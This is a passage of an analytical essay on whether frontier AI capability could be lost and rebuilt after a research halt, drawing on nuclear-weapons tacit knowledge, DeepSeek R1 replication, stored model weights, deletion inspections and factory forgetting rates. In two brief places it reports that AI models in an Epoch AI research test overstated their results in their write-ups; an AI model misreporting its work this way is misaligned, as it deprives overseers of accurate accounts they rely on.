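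Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years and that it then spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in a few months. As with Hiroshima, competitors learned from the announcement that it could be done. They may also have been partway there already, and DeepSeek researchers had described the training algorithm behind R1 in an early 2024 paper. Staff who moved between American companies could have taken some of the knowledge with them, though this is less likely to explain DeepSeek's progress.

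DeepSeek disclosed much more than OpenAI had. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company released R1's weights, several smaller models, the code for running them and a description of the training. The release did not include the training code or data. Other groups began trying to reproduce the method almost at once. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists projects at Hugging Face, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the University of California, Berkeley, among others. By May there were enough attempts to survey, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that researchers still had much to learn about the best algorithm and the best way to reward a model.

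The most informative attempt is *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model to which DeepSeek had applied its method, so the results were directly comparable. DeepSeek's version had scored 47 percent on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, but the team got only 30 percent when it used the published algorithm in its basic form. Other groups had had similar trouble, and the team suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out critical details.

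The published algorithm has the model answer each question several times and rewards the answers that do better than the average of the group. If *r* is the reward for one answer, the training signal is

(*r* − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

When every answer is right, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. This happened with more questions as training went on. The team then replaced questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, which raised the score from 42 to 50 percent.

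Earlier changes had raised the score to 42. One of them loosened a limit on how much each training step could increase the probability of a piece of text. Under the usual limit of 20 percent, text with a 1 percent chance could rise only to 1.2 percent, so unusual ideas rarely became common and the model's answers became almost identical. Raising the limit to 28 percent helped. The team also changed how it treated very long answers.

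DAPO appeared on 17 March 2025, about two months after R1, and slightly exceeded DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps. DeepSeek is not among the institutions listed on the paper. The team could still have talked to someone at DeepSeek or hired someone from there, but the paper attributes the improvement to the team's own experiments.

The first result, 30 percent instead of 47, supports premise 1, because the published description was not enough. But premise 2 says that the remaining knowledge is held by people who pass it on by working together, and the later work counts against this because the team filled the gap on its own. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether the team's solutions matched DeepSeek's. The team then published its solutions with the code and data, so the next group had much less to discover. By June 2026 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) was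 presenting R1's training procedure as the standard reference for the field.

The DAPO team reproduced R1's method only for mathematics, and on a model about a twentieth the size of R1, which has 671 billion weights. The team had experienced staff and plenty of chips. The example shows how quickly active researchers can fill gaps in a report, which is easier than recovering a field that nobody has practised for decades.

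### Failed runs and nuclear tests

The DAPO team could diagnose its problems because the program recorded the model's score and how varied its answers were during training. When the answers became too alike, the team could see it on a graph, change one thing and try again. Engineers also usually save copies of the weights during a long run. If the model's error suddenly rises, they can go back to an earlier copy and continue with different settings.

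The United States carried out about a thousand nuclear tests in 47 years, while Hugging Face's engineers ran four times as many experiments for a single manual. Each nuclear explosion destroyed the device and the instruments closest to it, which had to send their readings up a cable before the blast reached them. If the yield was wrong, the designers could not reassemble the bomb and explode it again with one part changed.

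This difference affects how long it takes to recover a lost skill, so it matters for premise 4, that recreating a tacit skill may be no easier than creating it the first time. People can relearn a skill by trial and error if each trial is cheap and they can see why it failed. Chen taught himself machine learning this way. He was a Wall Street trader when a computer program beat a champion at the board game Go, and he learned after work by reproducing a well-known system that plays Atari games. He tells newcomers that three to six months on such a project will bring them close to the frontier, because the field is still shallow compared with mathematics or physics. He presumably means the frontier of ideas, since people can't learn to manage a huge training run on a home computer.

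Feedback helps only people or agents who pay attention to it. The most common mistake Salunkhe and colleagues saw was writing out a whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Similarly, in the AiScientist experiments, the system's more successful attempts spent more effort on checking and ran fewer experiments than the unsuccessful ones, and its average score fell by 6.4 points when it could no longer keep a shared record of its work in files. Knowing what to check is a skill, but a beginner can learn it much faster on a computer than at a nuclear test site.

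All of this depends on people having computers to practise on. A halt that also took away large numbers of chips would leave people with fewer chances to experiment, so learning to train large models would become more like learning to design nuclear bombs.

### The skill of very large runs

The largest training runs already resemble nuclear tests in some ways. They occupy so many chips that even a rich company can't repeat them at will, and some faults appear only at full size. Engineers can practise on small models, but they have to judge whether the lessons carry over to larger ones.

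Few organisations have had this skill. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that until DeepSeek's success only three to five companies, all American, could produce frontier models. He thought DeepSeek was notable because a Chinese company had matched their engineering for the first time. But the American companies also had far more money and chips than almost anyone else, so it is hard to know how much of their lead came from skill.

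OpenAI's experience in 2025 is better evidence that the skill is hard to keep. The Information reported that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining while Google pulled ahead with Gemini 3. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text and other data. The Decoder added that the trouble had also shown up during the development of GPT-5. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that OpenAI had used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, as the basis for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, one of the world's most experienced laboratories built several generations of flagship models without a new pretrained model.

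Chen said OpenAI had spent half a year "building that muscle" for pretraining and assembling a new team, though he did not say it had forgotten how to pretrain models. He believed the company could now compete with Gemini 3, but he had an incentive to say so in an interview. OpenAI may have kept GPT-4o because improving its reasoning was a better use of the chips, not because it had lost any skill. Pretraining may also have become harder as models grew, giving the engineers a new problem to solve. Even if the company had lost some of its skill, recovery took months, with its staff, records and computers all in place.

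Repeating an old success seems much easier than producing a new one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked three of the engineers behind GPT-4.5 how small a team could rebuild GPT-4, which had taken hundreds of people and almost all of the company's effort. According to dev.ua, Alex Paino thought five to ten people would be enough. Daniel Selsam said that knowing somebody else has done a thing makes it a lot easier, which is also the first advantage that MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute to later bomb-makers.

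Paino's five to ten people would be OpenAI engineers who had the company's code and remembered the work. His estimate shows how much of the original effort went into finding out what to do, but not how much of that knowledge is in the files. To learn that, a company would have to give the files and enough chips to capable people who had never trained a large model, and forbid them to ask anyone for help, as Livermore did with its three physicists. No AI company appears to have published such an experiment.

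## Trained weights as stored skill

The uninvention argument divides knowledge into what people have written down, which libraries and archives keep, and the rest, which is lost when the people who have it die. This assumes that nobody can store a skill without first putting it into words. That was reasonable in 1995, but the weights of a trained model are an exception. The weights are numbers, and nobody, including the engineers who trained the model, can say what most of them mean, yet anyone with the file can copy it exactly and use the skill.

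A frontier model can find a bug in a program or a gap in a proof, though its developers never wrote rules for doing either. Training adjusted the model's weights to improve its answers. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, which would fill more than a billion pages at 500 to a page, and reading them would not make a programmer better at finding bugs.

MacKenzie and Spinardi defined explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols. Weights are symbols, so on a strict reading they are explicit. But the definition combined two properties that usually go together, being understandable and being copyable. People can copy weights without understanding them, and copying is what matters for surviving a hiatus. Farmers similarly kept varieties of wheat going for thousands of years without knowing what was in the seeds, though they had to keep sowing and harvesting them.

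AI systems that prove theorems show that a skill can stay unstated even when a computer checks every result. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a trained network suggests steps and a separate program checks the proof. The checker can confirm that the proof is correct, but it doesn't show why the network tried one route and ignored thousands of others. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, argue that whatever guides the search stays in the weights, so "the test has moved the tacit component, not removed it". They are promoting a computer memory of their own design, but this observation doesn't depend on it.

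### Blueprints, warheads and retired designers

Building from a blueprint takes skill. Khariton's team had a description and diagram of the American bomb and still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. Someone using a trained model needs a computer instead of that skill, and can ask for what they want in ordinary language. They don't have to understand the weights, but they do have to recognise a bad answer, which may also take skill.

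A warhead is more like a model in this respect, since soldiers can use one without knowing how its designers made it. But it ages, and it can't make another warhead. Engineers can learn something about how a warhead was made by taking it apart, but they can learn little about how a model was trained from its weights, because the file doesn't include the training data, the training code or a record of the failed runs. A model can, however, do some of the work of building its successor. If it can write training code, design experiments and interpret the results, part of the skill needed is in the file.

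A saved model is most like a retired weapons designer, who can answer questions that no manual covers. The designer has a limited number of years left and can train only a few people. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a copy started after sixty years would be as capable as it was when it was saved. But the designer has seen their own predictions fail and goes on learning. A model learns nothing while it is stored, and after a restart it will begin every task with the same old knowledge unless people train it further or give it notes.

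### What a saved model needs

At one byte per weight, R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary portable hard drive. Running it normally requires enough chips to hold all the weights in fast memory, which means at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes each. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so a country with far too few to train a new model could still run models it already had.

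Chips wear out, and a world that had also closed its chip factories would eventually have none left. Other computers could do the same arithmetic more slowly. R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights to write each word or part of a word, at roughly two operations per weight, or about 74 billion operations in total. A good desktop computer from 2010 could do that in a few seconds if it had enough memory. At that speed, a page might take half an hour or more, which would be too slow for running experiments but bearable for asking advice.

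Software is easier to overlook. A file of weights is a long list of numbers, and running it requires code that arranges the numbers and multiplies them in the right order. It also requires a tokenizer, a small file that converts text into numbers the model can process. With the wrong tokenizer, even a perfect copy of the weights would produce gibberish. All this code runs on top of other programs written for particular chips, and those go out of date within years. Hobbyists keep forty-year-old video games playable by writing programs that imitate the old machines, so the problem can be solved, but somebody has to keep the documentation or work it out again.

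The copies also have to stay intact. Disks and tapes fail, so an archivist has to keep several copies in different places and move them to new storage from time to time. The archivist can check a copy by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if even one digit of the file does. If the file is encrypted, somebody has to keep the key too. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but a halt could put AI companies out of business.

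Ordinary computer engineers could do all of this work without the skill of the people who trained the model. A world without AI research would still employ plenty of such engineers.

### Destroying every copy

Erasing the skill stored in a model's weights would require deleting every copy of them, which is no longer feasible for some models. DeepSeek, for example, let anyone download R1's weights, and nobody has a complete list of the people who did.

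Most leading American companies keep the weights of their best models to themselves, so deleting them is at least conceivable. But even a private model exists in many places. The company may run it in several data centres, some owned by other firms, and will have backups. Its engineers have saved earlier copies during training and built later versions from the same pretrained model. An employee or a spy may have taken a copy. Some of the skill may also survive in other models. For example, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's answers, so deleting R1 would not remove what they learned.

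Erasing a single copy is easy. An engineer can overwrite or shred the disk, and if the file is encrypted, destroying every copy of the key makes the file unreadable. Inspectors can also test whether a particular device has been wiped. They fill its entire memory with random data, then ask for the data back. If the device returns all of it, there was no room for anything else. The test works only if the inspectors know how much memory the device has and are sure that it isn't fetching the data from another machine.

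Inspectors can't test a device they don't know about. A company can prove that it has a model by running it, but it cannot prove that it has no hidden copy. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with hidden material, but they have more evidence to work with. Fissile material comes from large plants, so they can compare what a country could have produced with what it declares. Copying a model's file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and the copy can be stored on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

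Inspectors would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as logs of who opened the files, interviews with staff, and reports from informers. This might persuade them that a company had probably complied. A successful agreement would also make cheating more tempting, because a hidden frontier model would be worth far more once everyone else had deleted theirs. Heavy use of the model would be much harder to hide than the model itself, because it takes a data centre.

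Human skill is easier to get rid of than trained weights in one respect. Weapons designers retire and die whether or not their government keeps its promises, and the government cannot store copies of them.

### Whether a saved model could replace lost researchers

A saved model would be useful after a hiatus even if it were only a manual that could answer questions. It would weaken the uninvention argument much more if it could do the work of the people who had gone. Its ability to do that would depend heavily on when the halt began, because models have been improving fast.

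The AI evaluation organisation METR tests public models on skills that matter for AI research. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these skills were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. So a model saved in late 2026 could probably do more of a researcher's work than one saved a year earlier.

Some of the best evidence that models already speed up frontier research comes from a METR study of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, examining internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast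 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

This estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI. If that is right, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so the models made a large difference. But the models were helping experienced researchers, and the assessment does not show what they could do without those researchers.

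Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redactions make the assessment hard to check. They also suggest that some of the company's most valuable knowledge is explicit, because a few paragraphs in a public report could apparently reveal it.

Experienced researchers are valuable partly because they know which experiments are worth running, the kind of judgment that seemed hardest to store. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) write that AI can already do some of the better-defined work, such as programming, creating datasets and improving a method against a fixed measure. They consider it less clear whether AI can carry out a research project from start to finish.

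The research group Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test had never seen the paper, and they ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

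Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method in training, so they were not fair test subjects. People restarting AI research after a hiatus, however, would want a model with that kind of knowledge. They would mostly be trying to repeat earlier work, and a saved model would have been trained on much of the literature about it. Epoch AI's test was therefore harder in an important way than the task these people would face. Still, the newer models did not fully solve the test, even with prior exposure to the method.

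AI models also struggle with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

On this evidence, a model saved in late 2026 could replace much of the lost researchers' labour, but it is doubtful how much of their judgment it could replace. People would have most trouble checking its work. Anthropic's speed-up happened in a company full of experts who could recognise a bad result, but after sixty years nobody who had trained a frontier model would be left. If the saved model overstated its findings, as the models in Epoch AI's test did, its users might not notice. Unlike weapons designers who cannot test, however, users with enough chips could follow the model's advice,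 train a new model and measure whether it was any better.

Relying on models may also leave people with less skill when a halt begins. Chuma and colleagues cite a study in which experienced endoscopists, after a few months of routinely using AI, found fewer growths when they worked without it. In another study they cite, developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned without. If something similar is happening to AI researchers, a halt that also took away their models would leave them less able to start again than you would expect from the number of trained people.

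### The dispute over what models can know

Harry Collins, whose study of the TEA laser did much to establish the importance of tacit knowledge, thinks models lack the most important kind. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that new scientific knowledge takes shape in conversation among small groups of experts who trust one another. Little of this conversation is published. Models learn mostly from text, so they pick up the knowledge only after the experts have more or less agreed and written it down.

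Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard type of detector. One of them called it "professionally done", but they recognised it as fringe science and decided not to study it. They had not heard of the author or the journal, and the paper reminded them of others by people who reject relativity. They had learned what to ignore during their training and by talking to colleagues, not from a textbook, and Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge.

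In another study, *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), models answered a question about detecting an unusual gravitational wave. Most of the answers were bland, and some contained bizarre suggestions that showed no experience of the experiment. People who work on it know, for example, that they cannot turn a large detector to point in a new direction, although anybody could have put that particular fact in a manual.

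To show that models depend on what people have already discussed, Collins and Thorne wrote a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others contain goats. The host then opens a different box to reveal a goat. The contestant can double their chance of winning the car by switching to the remaining box. In the new version, the players are the survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models that Collins and Thorne tried in April 2025 recommended switching. The ten people whose answers they counted all mentioned that a goat might now be worth more than a car.

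The contrast is striking, but the test was a little unfair to the models. Collins and Thorne left out four human replies, including two that said only yes or no. People who ask about this game usually want to know how to win the car, so the models' answer reflected a natural reading of the question. The models tested were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

Collins and Thorne also claim that models fail on any question the written record doesn't discuss. Later events have made this hard to accept as a general rule. In July 2026, people using Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and no existing text contained the answer. Collins and Thorne do, however, make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, in which experts agree so completely on methods that research consists of solving well-defined puzzles.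 Mathematics might qualify, since a computer can check a proof.

Much therefore depends on whether machine learning is hypernormal too. Parts of it are, because a lower error or a higher score can settle which method is better. But it takes judgment to decide what to measure and which line of research deserves a large share of the chips. Chen and his colleague make these decisions at OpenAI every month or two.

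Collins and Thorne accept that the barrier may not be permanent. They can imagine a model that joins a group of experts and learns from their talk, as Collins did over 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. They think the model would also need something like a physicist's general training. They count emails and text messages as conversation when the people already know each other. An AI company could train a model on its large store of such messages and on its engineers' comments on one another's code. That would capture some of the talk that never reaches a published paper, but not what people only said aloud.

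If Collins is right that this knowledge belongs to a community, it would disappear with the community even if all the files survived. People starting again after a long hiatus would have to form a new community and develop their own sense of what to take seriously. They might do this quite well, but it would take time.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, asks the narrower question of whether anything inside a model fits the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge. Under this definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes a real mechanism that guides its behaviour, even though nobody has written the rule into it.

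A model that completes both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris" might have memorised each sentence separately. But if a single mechanism produces all its answers about the tower's location, it meets Davies's main condition. Researchers can find out which is true by interfering with the model. In an experiment that Budding discusses, Meng and colleagues disrupted a model's internal activity and then restored it piece by piece until the right answer came back, which showed them where the fact was stored. They then edited the weights there to move the tower to Berlin, and the model's output mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it. If the model had memorised the sentences separately, the edit would have changed only one of its answers.

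Davies thought that neural networks could not have tacit knowledge. He also required all inputs with a similar meaning to share some identical feature that sets off the mechanism, but a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replaces this condition with a weaker one, that the representations be close to one another, and argues that it serves the same purpose. Anyone who thinks the original condition was justified can reject her conclusion. She calls the evidence preliminary and leaves open whether models have knowledge in any stronger sense.

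Budding's claim is compatible with Collins and Thorne's, because a model may contain mechanisms that nobody has put into words and still lack what experts learn from each other. Her example also has limited bearing on uninvention, because the location of the Eiffel Tower is widely written down. It shows that a model can store a fact in a tacit form, whereas the uninvention argument is about skills that have no explicit form.

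### Drawing out the rules that experts follow

A model can also help preserve a skill by describing it while there are still experts to observe. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with people who teach mathematics to children. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a pupil's mistake and turned their explanations into a three-step procedure. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 conversations that ended in a mistake, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply, and asked it to work out how the experts were thinking and write that down as a series of steps.

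They then gave 456 people who had never tutored mathematics one of several sets of guidance, or none, and asked them to reply to pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o marked each reply out of ten for how useful and how caring it was. The table compares the novices' average marks with those of experts replying to the same mistakes.

| Guidance given to novices | Average difference from experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points lower |
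| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing any conversations | 0.48 points lower |
| The procedure from interviews with experts | 0.43 points lower |
| GPT-4o's steps, drawn from the conversations | 0.09 points higher |

The conversations made the difference, so GPT-4o had learned something from the experts' behaviour that the experts had failed to convey in interviews. Most of it concerned tone. GPT-4o's steps had tutors acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, whereas the procedure from the interviews listed encouragement as one option among ten. Replies written with the two sets of guidance did not differ significantly in usefulness. GPT-4o marked the replies and could have favoured its own advice, although Cho and colleagues found similar results with other models.

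The experts could presumably have explained that they try to be kind if somebody had asked, so in Collins's terms this was relational tacit knowledge. But interviewers often don't know what to ask, and experts may not realise what is worth mentioning, which is why the builders of the TEA laser left out so much. A model trained on what experts do can avoid both problems.

The method needs many recorded examples. AI companies are better placed than weapons laboratories were, because much of an engineer's work is already recorded in code, messages and experimental results. A company that expected a halt could ask its models to work out from these records how its engineers choose experiments or notice that a run is going wrong. Nobody knows how well this would work for skills that take years to learn. What an engineer learns from watching dozens of training runs fail may not fit on a short list,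 as the tutors' missing rules did.

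## How long rebuilding would take after a halt

Economists have measured how fast factories lose the benefit of experience when production slows or stops. Nobody has done the same for weapons laboratories or AI companies, so the factory figures are the best starting point for estimating what a halt would do to either.

### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft factories

Factories usually need fewer hours of labour per ship or aircraft as they build more. The traditional rule for aircraft, which dates from 1936, is that labour per plane falls by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubles. A plane finished ten years ago counts as much in that total as one finished last month, so the rule makes no allowance for lost skill.

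In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped this assumption. In their model, which other economists adopted, a firm carries over only part of its experience from one month to the next and then adds what it has just produced:

experience this month = (*r* × experience last month) + last month's output

The firm retains a share *r* of its experience each month. If *r* is 1, its experience equals its total output to date. If *r* is less than 1, recent work counts for more than old work, and a firm that stops producing loses the same percentage of its remaining experience every month.

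Argote and her colleagues applied the model to Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards built to a standard design during the Second World War. They estimated that the yards retained about 75 percent of their experience from month to month. At that rate, a yard that stopped work would have about 3 percent of its experience left after a year.

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) found slower forgetting at Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984. Output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. Labour per plane fell steadily at first, and the 112th plane took about a sixth as many hours as the first. Then the hours began to rise, which should not happen if experience only accumulates. Benkard could explain most of the pattern by assuming that Lockheed retained 96 percent of its experience each month, or 61 percent each year.

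Individual workers at Lockheed may have forgotten very little, but when the company cut production it laid people off and often could not rehire them. The industry's union contract also let senior workers move into better jobs as they opened up, so one vacancy could put as many as ten people into work they had to learn. A halt to weapons or AI work would break up teams in the same way, well before people forgot how to do the work.

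Other economists think both estimates are too high. Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski blamed much of the rise in Lockheed's costs on strikes and parts shortages (Clement 2011, *Is forgetting a problem?*). Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at their former employer, Lockheed's rival McDonnell Douglas, and knew how often these problems held up an assembly line. They had no figures for Lockheed's shortages and used a substitute, so their explanation is less secure for the L-1011 than for the McDonnell Douglas plane. They also found that costs returned to normal soon after strikes, during which supervisors had kept the line going. A short stop seems to do little harm if some people who know the work keep doing it.

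The Liberty ship estimate has held up less well. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson rebuilt the data from records in the National Archives and allowed for changes in the types of ship the yards were building. He found much less forgetting and concluded that the rate "may well be zero". In the Financial Times' *How economies forget*, César Hidalgo, who studies how economies learn, puts Thompson's estimate at a loss of 3 to 6 percent a month. Thompson's earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), had already shown that investment in equipment affected the measured rate of learning and that the yards gained some of their speed by building worse ships. If economists overstated the learning, their estimates of forgetting could easily be wrong too.

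| Estimate | Kept after a month | Kept after a year | Kept after ten years, if the rate held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 | 75% | 3% | Almost nothing |
| Lockheed L-1011, 2000 | 96% | 61% | Under 1% |
| Liberty ships, 2007 | 94–97%, possibly 100% | 48–69%, possibly 100% | 0.1–3%, possibly 100% |

None of these factories stopped for ten years, so the figures in the last column are calculated, not observed. For the ships alone, they range from almost total loss to no loss, so the measurements leave the result very uncertain.

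Design skills may last longer than factory skills. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* used seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm and found "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". Weapons design and AI research are more like these engineers' work than like riveting aircraft. But the firm was still taking on projects, so the data cannot show how much knowledge would have been lost if it had closed.

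Individuals get worse at things they stop doing. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies that found performance dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice, enough to move an average performer to about the bottom tenth. Mental skills faded faster than physical ones. The paper's own fit to the data puts half of the eventual loss in mental skills within about 48 days, compared with 106 days for physical skills. The loss then levels off, so a rusty expert keeps some skill. The studies measured loss from the end of training, so someone with ten years' practice might well lose less.

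### How long it takes to get experience back

Lockheed lost efficiency, which is far short of uninvention. The later planes took more hours of labour, but Lockheed could still build them with the same drawings and in the same plants. Benkard estimates that a factory that stopped for a year would need roughly 35 to 45 percent more labour for its next plane.

The equation also gives the time a factory would take to recover. Suppose a factory retains 96 percent of its experience each month, stops for a year, and then reopens at its old rate of output. It would take 33 months to get back to 90 percent of its old experience. If the stop were long enough for the factory to lose all its experience, reaching the same level would take 56 months. That is less than twice as long, despite the much longer stop, because the loss can't exceed the experience the factory had.

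In this model, a workforce that forgets quickly also recovers quickly. A shipyard that retained only 75 percent of its experience each month could recover from a total loss in eight months, because only its last few months of work had ever added much to its skill. A skill that takes many years of practice to acquire is slow to rebuild, whether or not people lose it quickly.

These calculations assume that a factory that has lost all its know-how starts again from scratch, which matches MacKenzie and Spinardi's premise that relearning a skill need not be easier than learning it the first time. In practice, the workers would have an old plane to look at and would know that it flew. On the other hand, the calculations assume that the buildings, machines and suppliers are still there, and they might not be after a long halt.

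Experience from related work would only partly help with rebuilding. When Lockheed introduced a version of the L-1011 with a shorter fuselage, only about 70 percent of its production experience carried over, although the same plants built both versions. Benkard thought even less would carry over to a different aircraft. Reactor engineers who moved to weapons, or programmers who moved to training large models, would presumably face a bigger change than Lockheed's workers did.

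### The slowest task

Rebuilding time is the time from a decision to resume until the lost capability exists again. People can do much of the work in parallel. A government can recruit and train staff while it builds plants and while its existing experts work on a design, so the total depends mainly on whichever task takes longest:

rebuilding time = the longest of (people, materials or chips, design or model) + the final assembly or training run

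Suppose a country needs four years to build plants for fissile material, three years to train its staff and two years to produce a design. If it does all three at once, it will be ready in a little over four years. A stolen blueprint would save no time, because the country would still have to wait for the plants. If it had kept its fissile material, it would be ready in about three years, because training the staff would then take the longest.

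Most bomb programmes took years to produce fissile material, so any delay from lack of skill could go unnoticed. Pakistan's programme is especially informative because China reportedly gave it uranium.

Some of the tasks depend on others. Los Alamos had to abandon its plutonium gun design once it received plutonium from reactors, and AI engineers similarly need chips to practise on. Delays in dependent tasks add up instead of overlapping, so the formula gives a minimum rebuilding time.

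It also leaves out unexpected tasks, such as relearning how to make Fogbank. Hidalgo gives the example of Polaroid film. Florian Kaps, an Austrian entrepreneur, took over the last factory, with its original equipment and a few experienced staff, after it was due to close in 2008. His company still needed years to make good colour film again.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The final step in rebuilding a frontier model is a training run. Its length is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it requires divided by the combined speed of the chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds divided by the number of chips.

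| What the developer has | Time |
|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 29 days |
| 1,000 chips | 8 years |
| 1,000 chips and methods ten times as efficient | 290 days |
| Saved weights | Minutes, to load the file |

The last figure assumes that the developer still has enough chips to run the model. DeepSeek's R1 is 671 gigabytes, so reading it from a drive at one gigabyte a second would take about eleven minutes.

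The speed in this example is about right for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, and engineers typically get about 40 percent of that in a large run. Newer chips are much faster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates training costs on Nvidia's later B200, running at half its maximum speed in less precise arithmetic, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that speed, the first three times in the table fall to about 5 days, 17 months and 51 days.

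The run is also small by current standards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and a run five times the size takes five times as long on the same chips. An older kind of model would need much less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount that 1,000 of the slower chips could perform in about four months.

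None of these figures allows for mistakes. Developers normally run many experiments before a big training run. A team with complete records could skip most of them, but a team working from published papers could not. If the experiments took as much computation as the run itself, the eight years would become sixteen, and many of the chips would fail before the end.

### Better methods during a halt

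The third row of the table depends on algorithmic progress, improvements in methods that let developers reach a given capability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure it, by how much less computation a developer now needs to match an older model or by how much better a model the developer can get from the same computation. The first is the relevant measure for somebody trying to recover a lost model, and the second for somebody trying to get ahead.

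*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that methods become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier finding of 2.7 times a year (22,000-fold over a decade), but could account for only about 2.25 times a year (3,360-fold). These estimates all predate the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in 2026, so they may understate the current rate.

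The difference matters a lot to a group with few chips. The next table shows how long the 10²⁶ FLOP run would take on 1,000 of the slower chips if other people kept improving methods and the group then used those improvements.

| Years of further research | Run time at 3.5 times a year | Run time at 2.25 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 years | 8 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 19 months |
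| 3 | 2 months | 8 months |

At the faster rate, a group with 1,000 chips could wait a little under two years for methods to become ten times as efficient, then train for 290 days. It would finish after about 2.6 years, instead of the eight it would need if it started at once. A limit on chips would therefore delay such a group less and less as research continued. For this reason, Scher and colleagues propose stopping research into better algorithms as well as large training runs.

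If research really stopped, the first row would apply indefinitely. The group could still use every method in the existing literature, but it would have to find any further improvements itself, with 1,000 chips for its experiments.

It isn't clear how many new methods research could find during a halt if it had fewer chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that new methods come from experiments, which need computation. In its model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of task that AI can complete. If so, taking away chips would also slow the discovery of new methods, even if nobody banned research. The paper calls this assumption contestable, since it rules out AI systems greatly speeding up progress through better software alone.

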